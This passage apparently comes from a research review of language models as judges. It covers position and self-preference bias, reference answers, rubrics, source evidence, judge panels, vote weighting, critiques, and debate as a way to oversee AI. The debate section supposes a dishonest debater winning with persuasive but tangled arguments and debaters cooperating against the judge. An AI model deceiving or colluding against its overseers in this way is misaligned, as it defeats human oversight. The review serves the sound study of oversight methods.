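| GPT-4 | 65% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 91% |
| Claude-v1 | 24% | 91% |

When swapping the order of two answers changed a judge's choice, the judge usually favoured whichever answer came first. Some pairs were nearly tied, so the order effect should be smaller when one answer is clearly better. GPT-4 did best on both tests, but there were only three judges, including Anthropic's early model Claude-v1, and their sizes are undisclosed. These results therefore can't show that order bias grows steadily as judges get smaller.

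Developers often tell the judge to ignore these things. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes an instruction to avoid position bias and not to let length influence the judgment. A model may not be able to follow such an instruction. It is safer to run each comparison in both orders and count a changed choice as a tie, as Krumdick and colleagues did. This doubles the number of comparisons the judge must make and gives no verdict on the pairs where order decided its choice.

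An answer's length doesn't always affect a weak judge's score much. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges scored 300 answers one at a time. The correlation between length and score was 0.09 for LLaMA-3-8B and −0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. The longest answer had only 365 characters, though, so the result may not apply to answers of several paragraphs.

The effect of a confident style is harder to measure. GPT-4o's solution to the primes problem was well organised, and so was Vicuna's incorrect list about interest rates in the first section. But strong models tend to write more tidily and also make subtler errors, so when a judge misses more of their errors, either could be the cause. Separating the two would require giving the judge the same wrong answer in several styles.

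### Preference for its own answers and for similar models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers too highly. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought they had too little data to settle the question. Krumdick and colleagues later found that, on average, judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. The difference was especially large when the judge had no correct answer to compare with.

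A judge can accept its own wrong answer without recognising that it wrote it. If it misunderstood a question when answering, it is likely to misunderstand it again when judging, and then its wrong answer will look right. The formula for comparing answers assumed that the judge's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the answers it judges. If the judge always repeats the mistake in the answer, its false positive rate can be as high as $1-q$ instead of $(1-q)/k$.

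The same reasoning applies to any model that makes the same mistakes as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with 9 judges and 39 answering models on 8,707 questions that work both with and without answer options. They used the multiple-choice versions to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its answers were to the judge's. The judges then marked the models' free-text answers without seeing the answer key.

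Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so a measure of similarity has to correct for this. The researchers started from a measure called error consistency:

$$k_{\text{err}} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Two models that each get 60% right would match on $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of questions by chance. If they match on 76%, the score is 0.5. The researchers' own measure, CAPA, also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong option and how much probability they give each option.

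Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's as correct. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The judge overestimated both models' accuracy and ranked them in the wrong order.

Part of the link between similarity and scores comes from accuracy, because a more accurate model also tends to resemble a capable judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's scores was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in scores.

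This bias was generally larger in smaller judges. The correlation was 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B, and 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.45 for Llama-3.1-70B. Gemma 2 was the exception, with a correlation of 0.65 at both 9 and 27 billion parameters. Models from the same family may also share a writing style, so some of the effect may come from style rather than shared mistakes.

Using a different model as the judge therefore removes self-preference but may leave much of the problem. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so it will become harder to find a judge whose mistakes are independent.

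### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

A judge is consistent if it gives the same answer the same verdict each time. Its verdicts are valid if they reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. Tiwari's September 2026 experiment tested the consistency and validity of judges that run on a user's own computer. GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored it three times.

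| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus average human score, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |

LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one. Both judges were much larger than the model they judged, so their task was easier than judging a stronger model. The average correlation between any two human raters was 0.97, which is very high for scores out of 100 on tasks that included writing, so the experiment should be repeated with other raters.

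Repeating a judgment only helps with random error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the social sciences between reliability, which concerns random errors, and validity, which concerns systematic ones. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is consistent, but averaging ten readings won't correct it. Similarly, a judge that always picks the first of two answers never changes its verdict, but it is right only half the time if the correct answer is placed at random.

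A language model's errors are often systematic because the same text goes through the same weights each time. If the judge makes a mistake because it lacks a fact or overlooks a case, it will probably make the same mistake again. Krumdick and colleagues took a majority vote over five verdicts from each judge, but agreement with the experts was still poor on questions the judge couldn't answer.

Agreement between different judges can mislead in the same way. Tiwari's two judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, well above either judge's correlation with the human scores. They may have responded to the same features of the answers, or had the same gaps in knowledge.

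The results also varied by subject. On factual questions, the correlation with human scores was 0.59 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.68 for Qwen2.5-7B. On mathematics, it was 0.03 and 0.51. Each subject had only 60 answers, so small differences mean little, but the large gap in mathematics suggests that Qwen2.5-7B could follow the problems much better than LLaMA-3-8B.

### When there is no single correct answer

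A judge's verdict is wrong if it contradicts the answer key for a finance question with one right result. But people can reasonably prefer different answers to a request such as "write a friendly reminder about the meeting", so a verdict that differs from one person's preference may match another's.

In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie, and two human raters agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by being close to the majority opinion. Suppose each person picks the majority's choice with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 81% when $p$ is about 0.89. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with each person 89% of the time. GPT-4's higher agreement therefore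 doesn't show that it judges better than people, since the majority may have missed an error.

Disagreement among people also depends on the instructions they get. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries often used to test model judges. The original raters compared five summaries at once and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies had model judges score one summary at a time or compare two, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes changed the definition of fluency or left it out. A model may therefore disagree with the human ratings because it was given a different task.

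Training a judge on human ratings doesn't remove this problem, because the judge also learns the raters' biases and inconsistencies, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out.

Experts can also disagree on questions that have correct answers. Krumdick and colleagues' three experts had a written solution to mark against, but all three gave the same verdict of correct or incorrect on only 54% of the answers. They reached no clear verdict on another 14%, which the researchers left out, so the judges' scores cover only the answers on which most of the experts agreed.

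## Giving a weak judge references, rubrics, evidence or fellow judges

An unaided judge misses errors when it lacks a fact, overlooks a case or has no clear criteria. The person running an evaluation can often fix this without changing the judge, by giving it references, rubrics or evidence, or by adding other judges.

### Reference answers

A reference answer is a correct answer that the judge reads alongside the one it is marking, so marking becomes mostly a comparison.

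In one of the finance questions that Krumdick and colleagues collected, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. The task is to work out how this affects her 2023 accounts. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total over two years, which gives $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months to December. A judge that can't apply the accounting rule might accept an answer that records only the $3,000 she has paid, but with the reference it only has to compare $3,000 with $7,875.

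All five judges agreed more with the human experts when given expert-written references, both when marking one answer and when choosing between two. Qwen2.5-7B with these references could judge better than the much stronger GPT-4o without them. GPT-4o's own unchecked answers are a poor substitute for the expert-written references.

A machine-written reference can work if somebody checks it first. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The scores are again Cohen's kappa.

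| Reference | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.61 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer, edited to make it wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so the top two may be about equally good. But a wrong reference did far more harm than having none, and unchecked machine-written references are often wrong. GPT-4 wrote the 40 reference answers that come with MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

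A judge's own ability still matters when it has a good reference. With the expert's answer as the reference, agreement was 0.57 on questions the judge had itself answered incorrectly and 0.74 on those it had answered correctly.

Each finance question and its reference took about an hour to write and check. That is little work for a benchmark, because the same reference can be used to grade every model and every attempt. Writing references is impractical for new questions from users, and impossible where no expert can do the task.

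Some judges also use references badly. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 mark short factual answers against a reference. Its agreement with people, a kappa of 0.63, was lower than that of three smaller models. The researchers suspected that it was using its own knowledge instead of comparing the two texts, and an instruction not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.73. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse, so a prompt that works for one judge needs testing again on another.

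*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on the calls that models make to software tools. Most judges improved when they saw the correct call, but one model trained specifically for judging got worse.

References are least useful when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Giving the judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, and the judge probably mistook some of these differences for errors.

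### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of things a good answer should do. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. If $z_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, one way to combine the verdicts is

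$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a model tells Ana, "Full-time staff get 30 days, so at three days a week you get 18. You joined in April, which gives you eight months, or 12 days. You have taken 6, so you have 6 left." The company can ask five smaller questions about this answer instead of asking whether it is good.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from the full-time allowance of 30 days | 1 | Yes |
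| Reduces it to three fifths for part-time work | 2 | Yes |
| Counts nine months | 2 | No |
| Subtracts the 6 days already taken | 1 | Yes |
| Gives 7.5 days as the result | 4 | No |

The reply scores 4 out of 10, and the company can see where it went wrong. A judge is also less likely to overlook something that the rubric mentions. In the earlier problem about prime numbers, Qwen2.5-72B missed that GPT-4o had left out the case where both people pick 2. It would probably have noticed the omission if a criterion had covered that case. But whoever writes such a criterion already knows the solution, so a rubric like this is partly a reference answer split into criteria.

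*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compared judges of several sizes with and without rubrics. Rubrics brought judges of every size closer to human preferences, and the smaller judges benefited most. Rubrics that a model had written without seeing an expert's answer helped less. The paper also used judges to score a model's answers during training, then tested the model on medical questions. The model scored 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 31.7% with a reference answer alone, and 32.0% with rubrics written without a reference answer. It scored 35.9% with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers. So a rubric's structure seems to help on its own, and the knowledge it takes from a reference answer helps further.

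Small judges can do well with rubrics that a trained model writes for each question. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write short rubrics and gave the rubrics to an ordinary Qwen3 model, which chose between two answers. Across three benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% and the 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 87.6%. On the hard part of one benchmark, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, the smaller judge scored 81.1%, while two conventional reward models with 70 billion parameters scored 54.3% and 44.8%.

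The rubric doesn't account for all of that difference. Another 8-billion-parameter judge, which writes out its reasoning but isn't rubric-based, scored 76.1% on the same hard part and averaged 85.2%. The rubric writer also learned from examples written by a 235-billion-parameter model, so the small judge was relying on criteria derived from a much larger model.

For larger judges, how much rubrics help depends on the task. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) tested rubrics with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. They raised the judge's kappa with human experts from 0.61 to 0.68 on summaries and from 0.49 to 0.79 on written content. These gains come from the best of several ways of using the rubric criteria, so a new user should expect somewhat smaller ones.

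Writing the rubric is the difficult part, because the judge has to know what a good answer needs. *RubricBench* (2026) had judges choose between answers using no rubric, a rubric they wrote themselves, or one written by people. The judges' own rubrics led to worse verdicts than the human ones, and giving the models more computation didn't close the gap.

More criteria aren't always better either. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that splitting criteria too finely can produce checks for quirks of style, and that near-duplicate criteria count the same quality twice. In Ana's case, adding "the final number is correct" would double the weight of the last row. Liu, Yan and colleagues found plenty of redundancy in existing rubrics. When they randomly deleted a few criteria from the training data, the judge's accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage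 points.

Checking each criterion in a separate call multiplies the cost by the number of criteria. Checking them all in one call is cheaper, but the judge then has to keep track of every criterion at once.

### The source material

A judge may lack the document that would show whether an answer is right. Kumar and colleagues at Hosho give an example from a collection of answers written by assistants that look up passages first. Someone wanted to know what it usually costs to build another storey onto a home. The assistant found three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

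A judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also read the passages, it flagged the reply and pointed to the price range. If the passages had contained no prices, the same reply would have been correct, so a judge that sees only the reply can't tell the two cases apart, however capable it is.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on seven public datasets. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On one dataset, the judges had to decide whether statements agreed with a source. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Providing the source raised accuracy by about 0.2, while switching judges changed it by only about 0.02.

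Nearly all of the gain in this experiment came from the evidence. But the task favours evidence, because an error here means a conflict with the source, and finding one mostly takes careful reading. A hard mathematics problem already contains all the information the judge needs, so the judge's own ability matters much more. In the primes problem, no document would have supplied the missing case without also giving away the solution.

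In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. Mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Numbering the source's sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. Stating the requirements that the answer had to meet reduced false alarms by more.

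Giving a judge the wrong evidence can be worse than giving it none. A plausible but unrelated document of the same length raised the number of false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

Missing evidence does the most damage when a system acts on the judge's complaints. On a test of following instructions, a model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After it revised them using reports from a judge that couldn't see the task, they met 70%. Simply telling the model to revise its first answers raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%. The reports did nearly as much harm when Kumar and colleagues hid only the detailed requirements from the judge, as if they were in private instructions from the developer. That condition is closer to ordinary use, where a judge would at least see the user's request.

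A small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another may be enough to judge text based on a source. It found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a general language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it was barely better than chance on summaries, which reword their sources.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before their experiments and tested 81, of which 32 met the standard they had set. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. The large effect of showing the source is easy to believe, but other researchers need to replicate the smaller effects.

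### Judges that run code or search

Sometimes the evidence isn't in any document the evaluator has. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that find it themselves. Such a judge decides what to check, runs a program or a search, reads the result, and then either checks something else or gives its verdict.

Suppose an AI agent reports that it has changed a customer's address. The record of its work may look fine even if the change never reached the database, so a judge has to query the database to find out. Search helps similarly when the answer depends on a fact the judge doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a medicine. Without search, the judge may also reject a valid method because the method is unfamiliar.

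Running code shifts work that models do badly, such as long calculations, to software that does it reliably. Some judges of mathematics also translate the steps of a solution into formal statements that tools can check.

The judge still has to choose the right check. In the earlier example, a program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. A judge that writes its own tests can make the same omission, and a passing result will then make it more confident in a wrong verdict. A search can also mislead the judge by returning a plausible page about something else.

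You et al. compared five judges of this kind on three benchmarks and found "uneven" gains. Those benchmarks mostly measure agreement with people's preferences, which often don't depend on outside evidence, so the results may understate what tools can do. The extra steps also take time and cost money, and running code from the system under evaluation is risky unless the judge runs it in an isolated environment.

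### Panels of small judges

A panel asks several judges and combines their verdicts. Verga and colleagues built one from three smaller models, Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For factual questions, the panel took a majority vote on whether an answer contained the reference answer. The table compares its agreement with people, again measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

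| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three and cost between a seventh and an eighth as much at the prices of the time. But it was only slightly better than its best member, and Haiku alone beat the panel on HotpotQA. The comparison on Natural Questions also used the prompt that GPT-4 handled badly. With the better prompt, GPT-4 came within 0.04 of the panel.

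The clearer benefit of using a panel was less bias. On one set of questions, each judge overestimated its own model's accuracy more than the other judges did. A panel limits this effect because each model has at most one vote on its own answers. Across the models being judged, the panel's errors in estimating accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

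Checking for a reference answer is an easy task, and Verga and colleagues didn't test mathematics or reasoning. Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, had panels look for poor answers in free-form text. Panels of cheaper models agreed less well with careful human judgments than panels of the strongest models did. Small judges can apparently replace a large one when they mainly have to compare answers with a reference, but not when they have to recognise poor quality themselves.

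### When more votes make things worse

Votes help only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges always give the same verdict, the second and third add nothing. If each of the three instead accepts a particular wrong answer with probability $q$, independently of the others, a majority accepts it with probability $q^2(3-2q)$. With $q=0.2$, this is about 10%, so the vote roughly halves the risk. With $q=0.8$, it is about 90%, so the vote makes the error more likely.

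A set of wrong answers usually contains some that fool few judges and others that fool most. Suppose two-thirds of the wrong answers each fool a judge 70% of the time, and the rest fool it 10% of the time. A single judge accepts 50% of the wrong answers, and a majority of three accepts 53%. With more votes, the figure approaches 67%, because the majority ends up accepting every answer that fools most judges.

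This doesn't always lower precision, since voting may also rescue correct answers that a single judge would have rejected. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ calls accepts. Precision depends on these rates only through the ratio $F_k/T_k$. It follows, as Iyengar shows, that for a given question $k$ calls give lower precision than one call exactly when

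$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

In words, more votes lower precision when they multiply wrong acceptances by more than right ones.

Iyengar tested the effect of adding judge calls on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, sending each call to one of eight language models at random. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, going from one call to nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so if half the answers were correct, precision would fall from 64.7% to 64.1%. The judges' mistakes overlapped heavily, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight.

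That loss is tiny. When Iyengar applied the condition to each problem separately, nine calls lowered precision on 61% of problems, but the average hardly changed. The share of problems for which the system submitted a correct answer changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the eight extra calls had no practical benefit on MATH-500.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Success rose by 4.8 percentage points with 64 sampled answers per question, but by only 1.2 points with four.

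Even there, always making nine calls was a poor use of a fixed budget. If a judge call costs as much as writing an answer, nine calls leave much less money for new answers. Iyengar found that always making nine calls did 3.8 percentage points worse on GPQA than the best plan in hindsight, while always making one call did 2.6 points worse. The best number of calls depends on the task and the budget, so it has to be found with a pilot like the one described earlier. The pilot should record how the answers to each question fared. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates predicted that the extra calls would add 10 points on GPQA, about twice the real gain, because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question.

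A stricter rule accepts an answer only if every judge does. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies such juries for database queries, using the results of running the queries as ground truth. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and 30% of the answers are correct. If their errors are independent, the jury accepts 73% of the correct answers and 12.5% of the wrong ones, and precision rises from 44% to 71%. If they all make the same errors, precision stays at 44%. Judges like those in the MATH-500 test would fall in between.

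### Giving each judge a different job

Having judges check different things can make their mistakes differ. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) created many checkers by giving different instructions to two small models from 2024, Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. One checker might go through a solution step by step while another looks only at unit conversions. Each checker approves or rejects each candidate answer, and the system submits the one with the most approvals.

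In one example, five checkers examined a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. Three found the mistake. The fourth approved the solution without working through it, and the fifth looked for unit conversion errors and approved it because the problem had no units. A narrow check can therefore add a vote for a wrong answer simply because the check doesn't apply, unless the checker can abstain.

The researchers drew 16 answers to each question and compared this method with a plain majority vote. The table gives the percentage correct for the plain vote, then for the panel of checkers.

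| Model that wrote the answers | MATH | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | GPQA Diamond | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 → 61.7 | 55.3 → 59.3 | 36.0 → 43.0 | 62.0 → 75.0 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 70.3 → 72.7 | 71.7 → 72.3 | 45.0 → 49.0 | 84.0 → 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | 77.3 → 76.3 | 76.3 → 75.7 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 95.0 → 92.0 |

The checkers helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama and, to a lesser extent, Gemini-1.5-Pro, which is stronger than the Gemini model doing the checking. Lifshitz and colleagues present results like these as evidence that weak checkers can improve a stronger model. But for GPT-4o, the checkers never did better than a plain vote. The tests had 300 questions for the first two columns and 100 for the others, so most of these differences come from a handful of questions. The results fit the earlier finding that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch, and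 dividing up the checking didn't solve that problem.

### Weighting judges by their reliability

A simple vote counts good and poor verifiers equally. Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, gives more weight to reliable ones. The weights would be easy to find with plenty of labelled answers, and in one experiment with 33 reward models and model judges, the best weighted combination beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points. But with labels for only 1% of the data, the accuracy of such combinations dropped by 20.1% on average, so Weaver estimates reliability mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

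First it turns every score into an accept-or-reject verdict and removes the least informative verifiers. It then assumes that, once we know whether an answer is correct, one verifier's verdict tells us nothing more about another's. Let $c$ be the share of correct answers, which Weaver estimates from the few labelled ones. If verifier $i$ has a true positive rate $T_i$ and a false positive rate $F_i$, the probability that verifiers $i$ and $j$ both accept an answer is

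$$c\,T_iT_j + (1-c)\,F_iF_j$$

If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept with a probability equal to the product of their separate acceptance rates. Subtracting that product leaves

$$c(1-c)(T_i-F_i)(T_j-F_j)$$

A verifier that only guesses has $T_i=F_i$, so this quantity is zero and the verifier agrees with the others no more than chance would predict. If half the answers are correct, two verifiers that each accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones will both accept 41% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Weaver fits the verifiers' error rates to the agreement between every pair and to each verifier's overall acceptance rate.

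Weaver weights each verdict using the verifier's estimated rates of accepting correct answers ($T_i$) and incorrect ones ($F_i$). An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $T_i/F_i$, and a rejection multiplies them by $(1-T_i)/(1-F_i)$. If 30% of answers are correct, a verifier with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 might reject an answer that another with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 accepts. A plain vote would be tied, but Weaver divides the odds by 9 for the rejection and multiplies them by 1.8 for the acceptance, which leaves an 8% chance that the answer is correct.

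The method's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make errors independently. Two verifiers that make the same mistakes also agree more often than chance, which can lead the method to overestimate their reliability. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes do overlap, and that the overlap is greater among more capable models.

In the paper's own experiments, Weaver chose among many answers from Llama-3.3-70B using verifiers with at most 72 billion parameters. It averaged 87.7% across several reasoning and mathematics tests, about the level of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. This smaller model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

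Iyengar later applied Weaver's published scores to the answers he had used to test repeated judge calls. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of answers, while filtering with the judges reached about 81%. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call. The original paper reports an improvement on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset, so the choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Still, a user who had tested Weaver only on mathematics would have chosen the wrong method for these science questions.

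## Critiques and debate before a weak judge

References and rubrics have to come from someone who knows what a good answer contains. When nobody does, the judge can still get help from models as capable as the one that wrote the answer. A critic is a model that tells the judge about possible flaws in an answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposing positions. These models may be mistaken or arguing to win, so the judge needs claims it can check for itself.

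### One objection instead of a whole answer

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a programming problem about trees, which are networks that branch from a single node called the root. A node's subtree is the node plus everything below it. Given $n$ and $s$, the program has to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$, if one exists.

The submitted program treated a request as impossible only when $s$ was smaller than $n$. That check is too weak. Adding up the subtree sizes counts each node once for itself and once for every node above it. The root has nothing above it, so it counts once, while every other node counts at least twice. The smallest possible sum is therefore

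$$1 + 2(n-1) = 2n-1$$

In a tree with three nodes, the subtree sizes add up to at least 5. A root with two nodes directly below it reaches this minimum, with sizes 3, 1 and 1. If someone asks for three nodes and a sum of 3, the program's check passes even though no such tree exists.

Without a critic, the judge accepted the program. It worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, and wrote out a table of checks, but never tried an input like this one. When a critic stated the true minimum and gave a failing case, the judge derived the minimum itself, traced the input with three nodes and a sum of 3, and rejected the program.

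One failing input is enough to reject a program, but accepting it requires confidence that it works on every possible input. A judge that couldn't have written the program can still check the critic's objection by adding 3, 1 and 1. The critic also noticed a case that the answer leaves out, which unaided judges find hardest. But if an objection is wrong, the judge learns much less, because the program may have some other fault.

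An objection also has to be relevant to the verdict. In pilot debates about mathematics problems with known final answers, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through illogical steps, so a critic could find a real mistake without showing that the answer was wrong.

A judge can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, most with experts' notes on the specific errors. Researchers can use these notes to test whether a judge found the real error. Some arguments in the collection give the right verdict on a program but misidentify its faults. Most oversight experiments count only the verdict, so a judge that accepted such arguments could score well and then fail on harder problems.

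### Which messages the judge reads

Suppose a model counts eight months from April to December instead of nine, and so answers that Ana has 6 days of leave left. A judge could get any of four amounts of help in checking this answer.

| Protocol | What the judge reads before its verdict |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | Only the question, which the judge answers itself |
| Consultancy | The question, then a consultant's argument for 6 days, sometimes with questions from the judge and replies |
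| Single critique | The question, the answer of 6 days, then a critic's message that April to December is nine months |
| Debate | The question, one model's argument for 6 days and another's for 7.5, then their replies to each other |

The baseline is direct answering, in which the judge gets no help. If the judge does as well alone as it does with the other models' arguments, the arguments didn't help.

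The results also depend on who chooses the answer the consultant argues for. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant an answer, and half the time that answer is wrong. A judge that always agrees with such a consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge that always agrees scores as well as the consultant. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, such a judge would have scored 84% on questions where it had all the information the consultant had. Beating assigned consultancy is therefore much easier than beating open consultancy.

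### The theoretical case for debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed supervising AI through debate. Two equally capable models argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of this game, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

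Debate is based on the idea that a false answer has to rest on at least one false supporting claim. The opponent can challenge that claim, then the false part of its support, and so on until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, three rounds narrow 1,000 statements to one. The honest debater has to find the mistake, so the judge only has to check the last step. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover. Theorists have connected debate to these proofs to show that a limited judge can in principle supervise complex tasks.

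Debate works only if the debaters compete rather than cooperate against the judge, and the judge decides the final small disagreement correctly. Irving and colleagues left open whether people could follow the debates well enough to do that. A dishonest debater might also make an argument that is persuasive but too tangled for the judge to evaluate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later designed versions of debate to reduce this risk. They also designed one in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more.

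The guarantees also apply only to debaters that have finished training on the game. Most experiments instead prompt ordinary models to play the roles, so their results neither confirm nor refute the theory.

### Debates about a hidden text

The first experiments with language tasks used QuALITY, the collection of long stories from the 2022 sandwiching study. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. According to Kenton and colleagues, one or two rounds of debate between people didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later study, debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 as the debater.

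Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Language models argued for two different answers to a question about a story, and people and weaker models judged. The judges saw the arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the story. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or on their own, and their accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive.

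Consultancy had the opposite trend, with stronger consultants making judges less accurate. Recchia and colleagues, summarizing the same work, note that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, even though the researchers had assigned those consultants the wrong answer half of the time.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also works on other tasks. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The experiment used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, each with two possible answers, and took about five million model calls. The debates lasted three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time in each round.

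In three of the datasets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On these datasets, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than on its own. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves.

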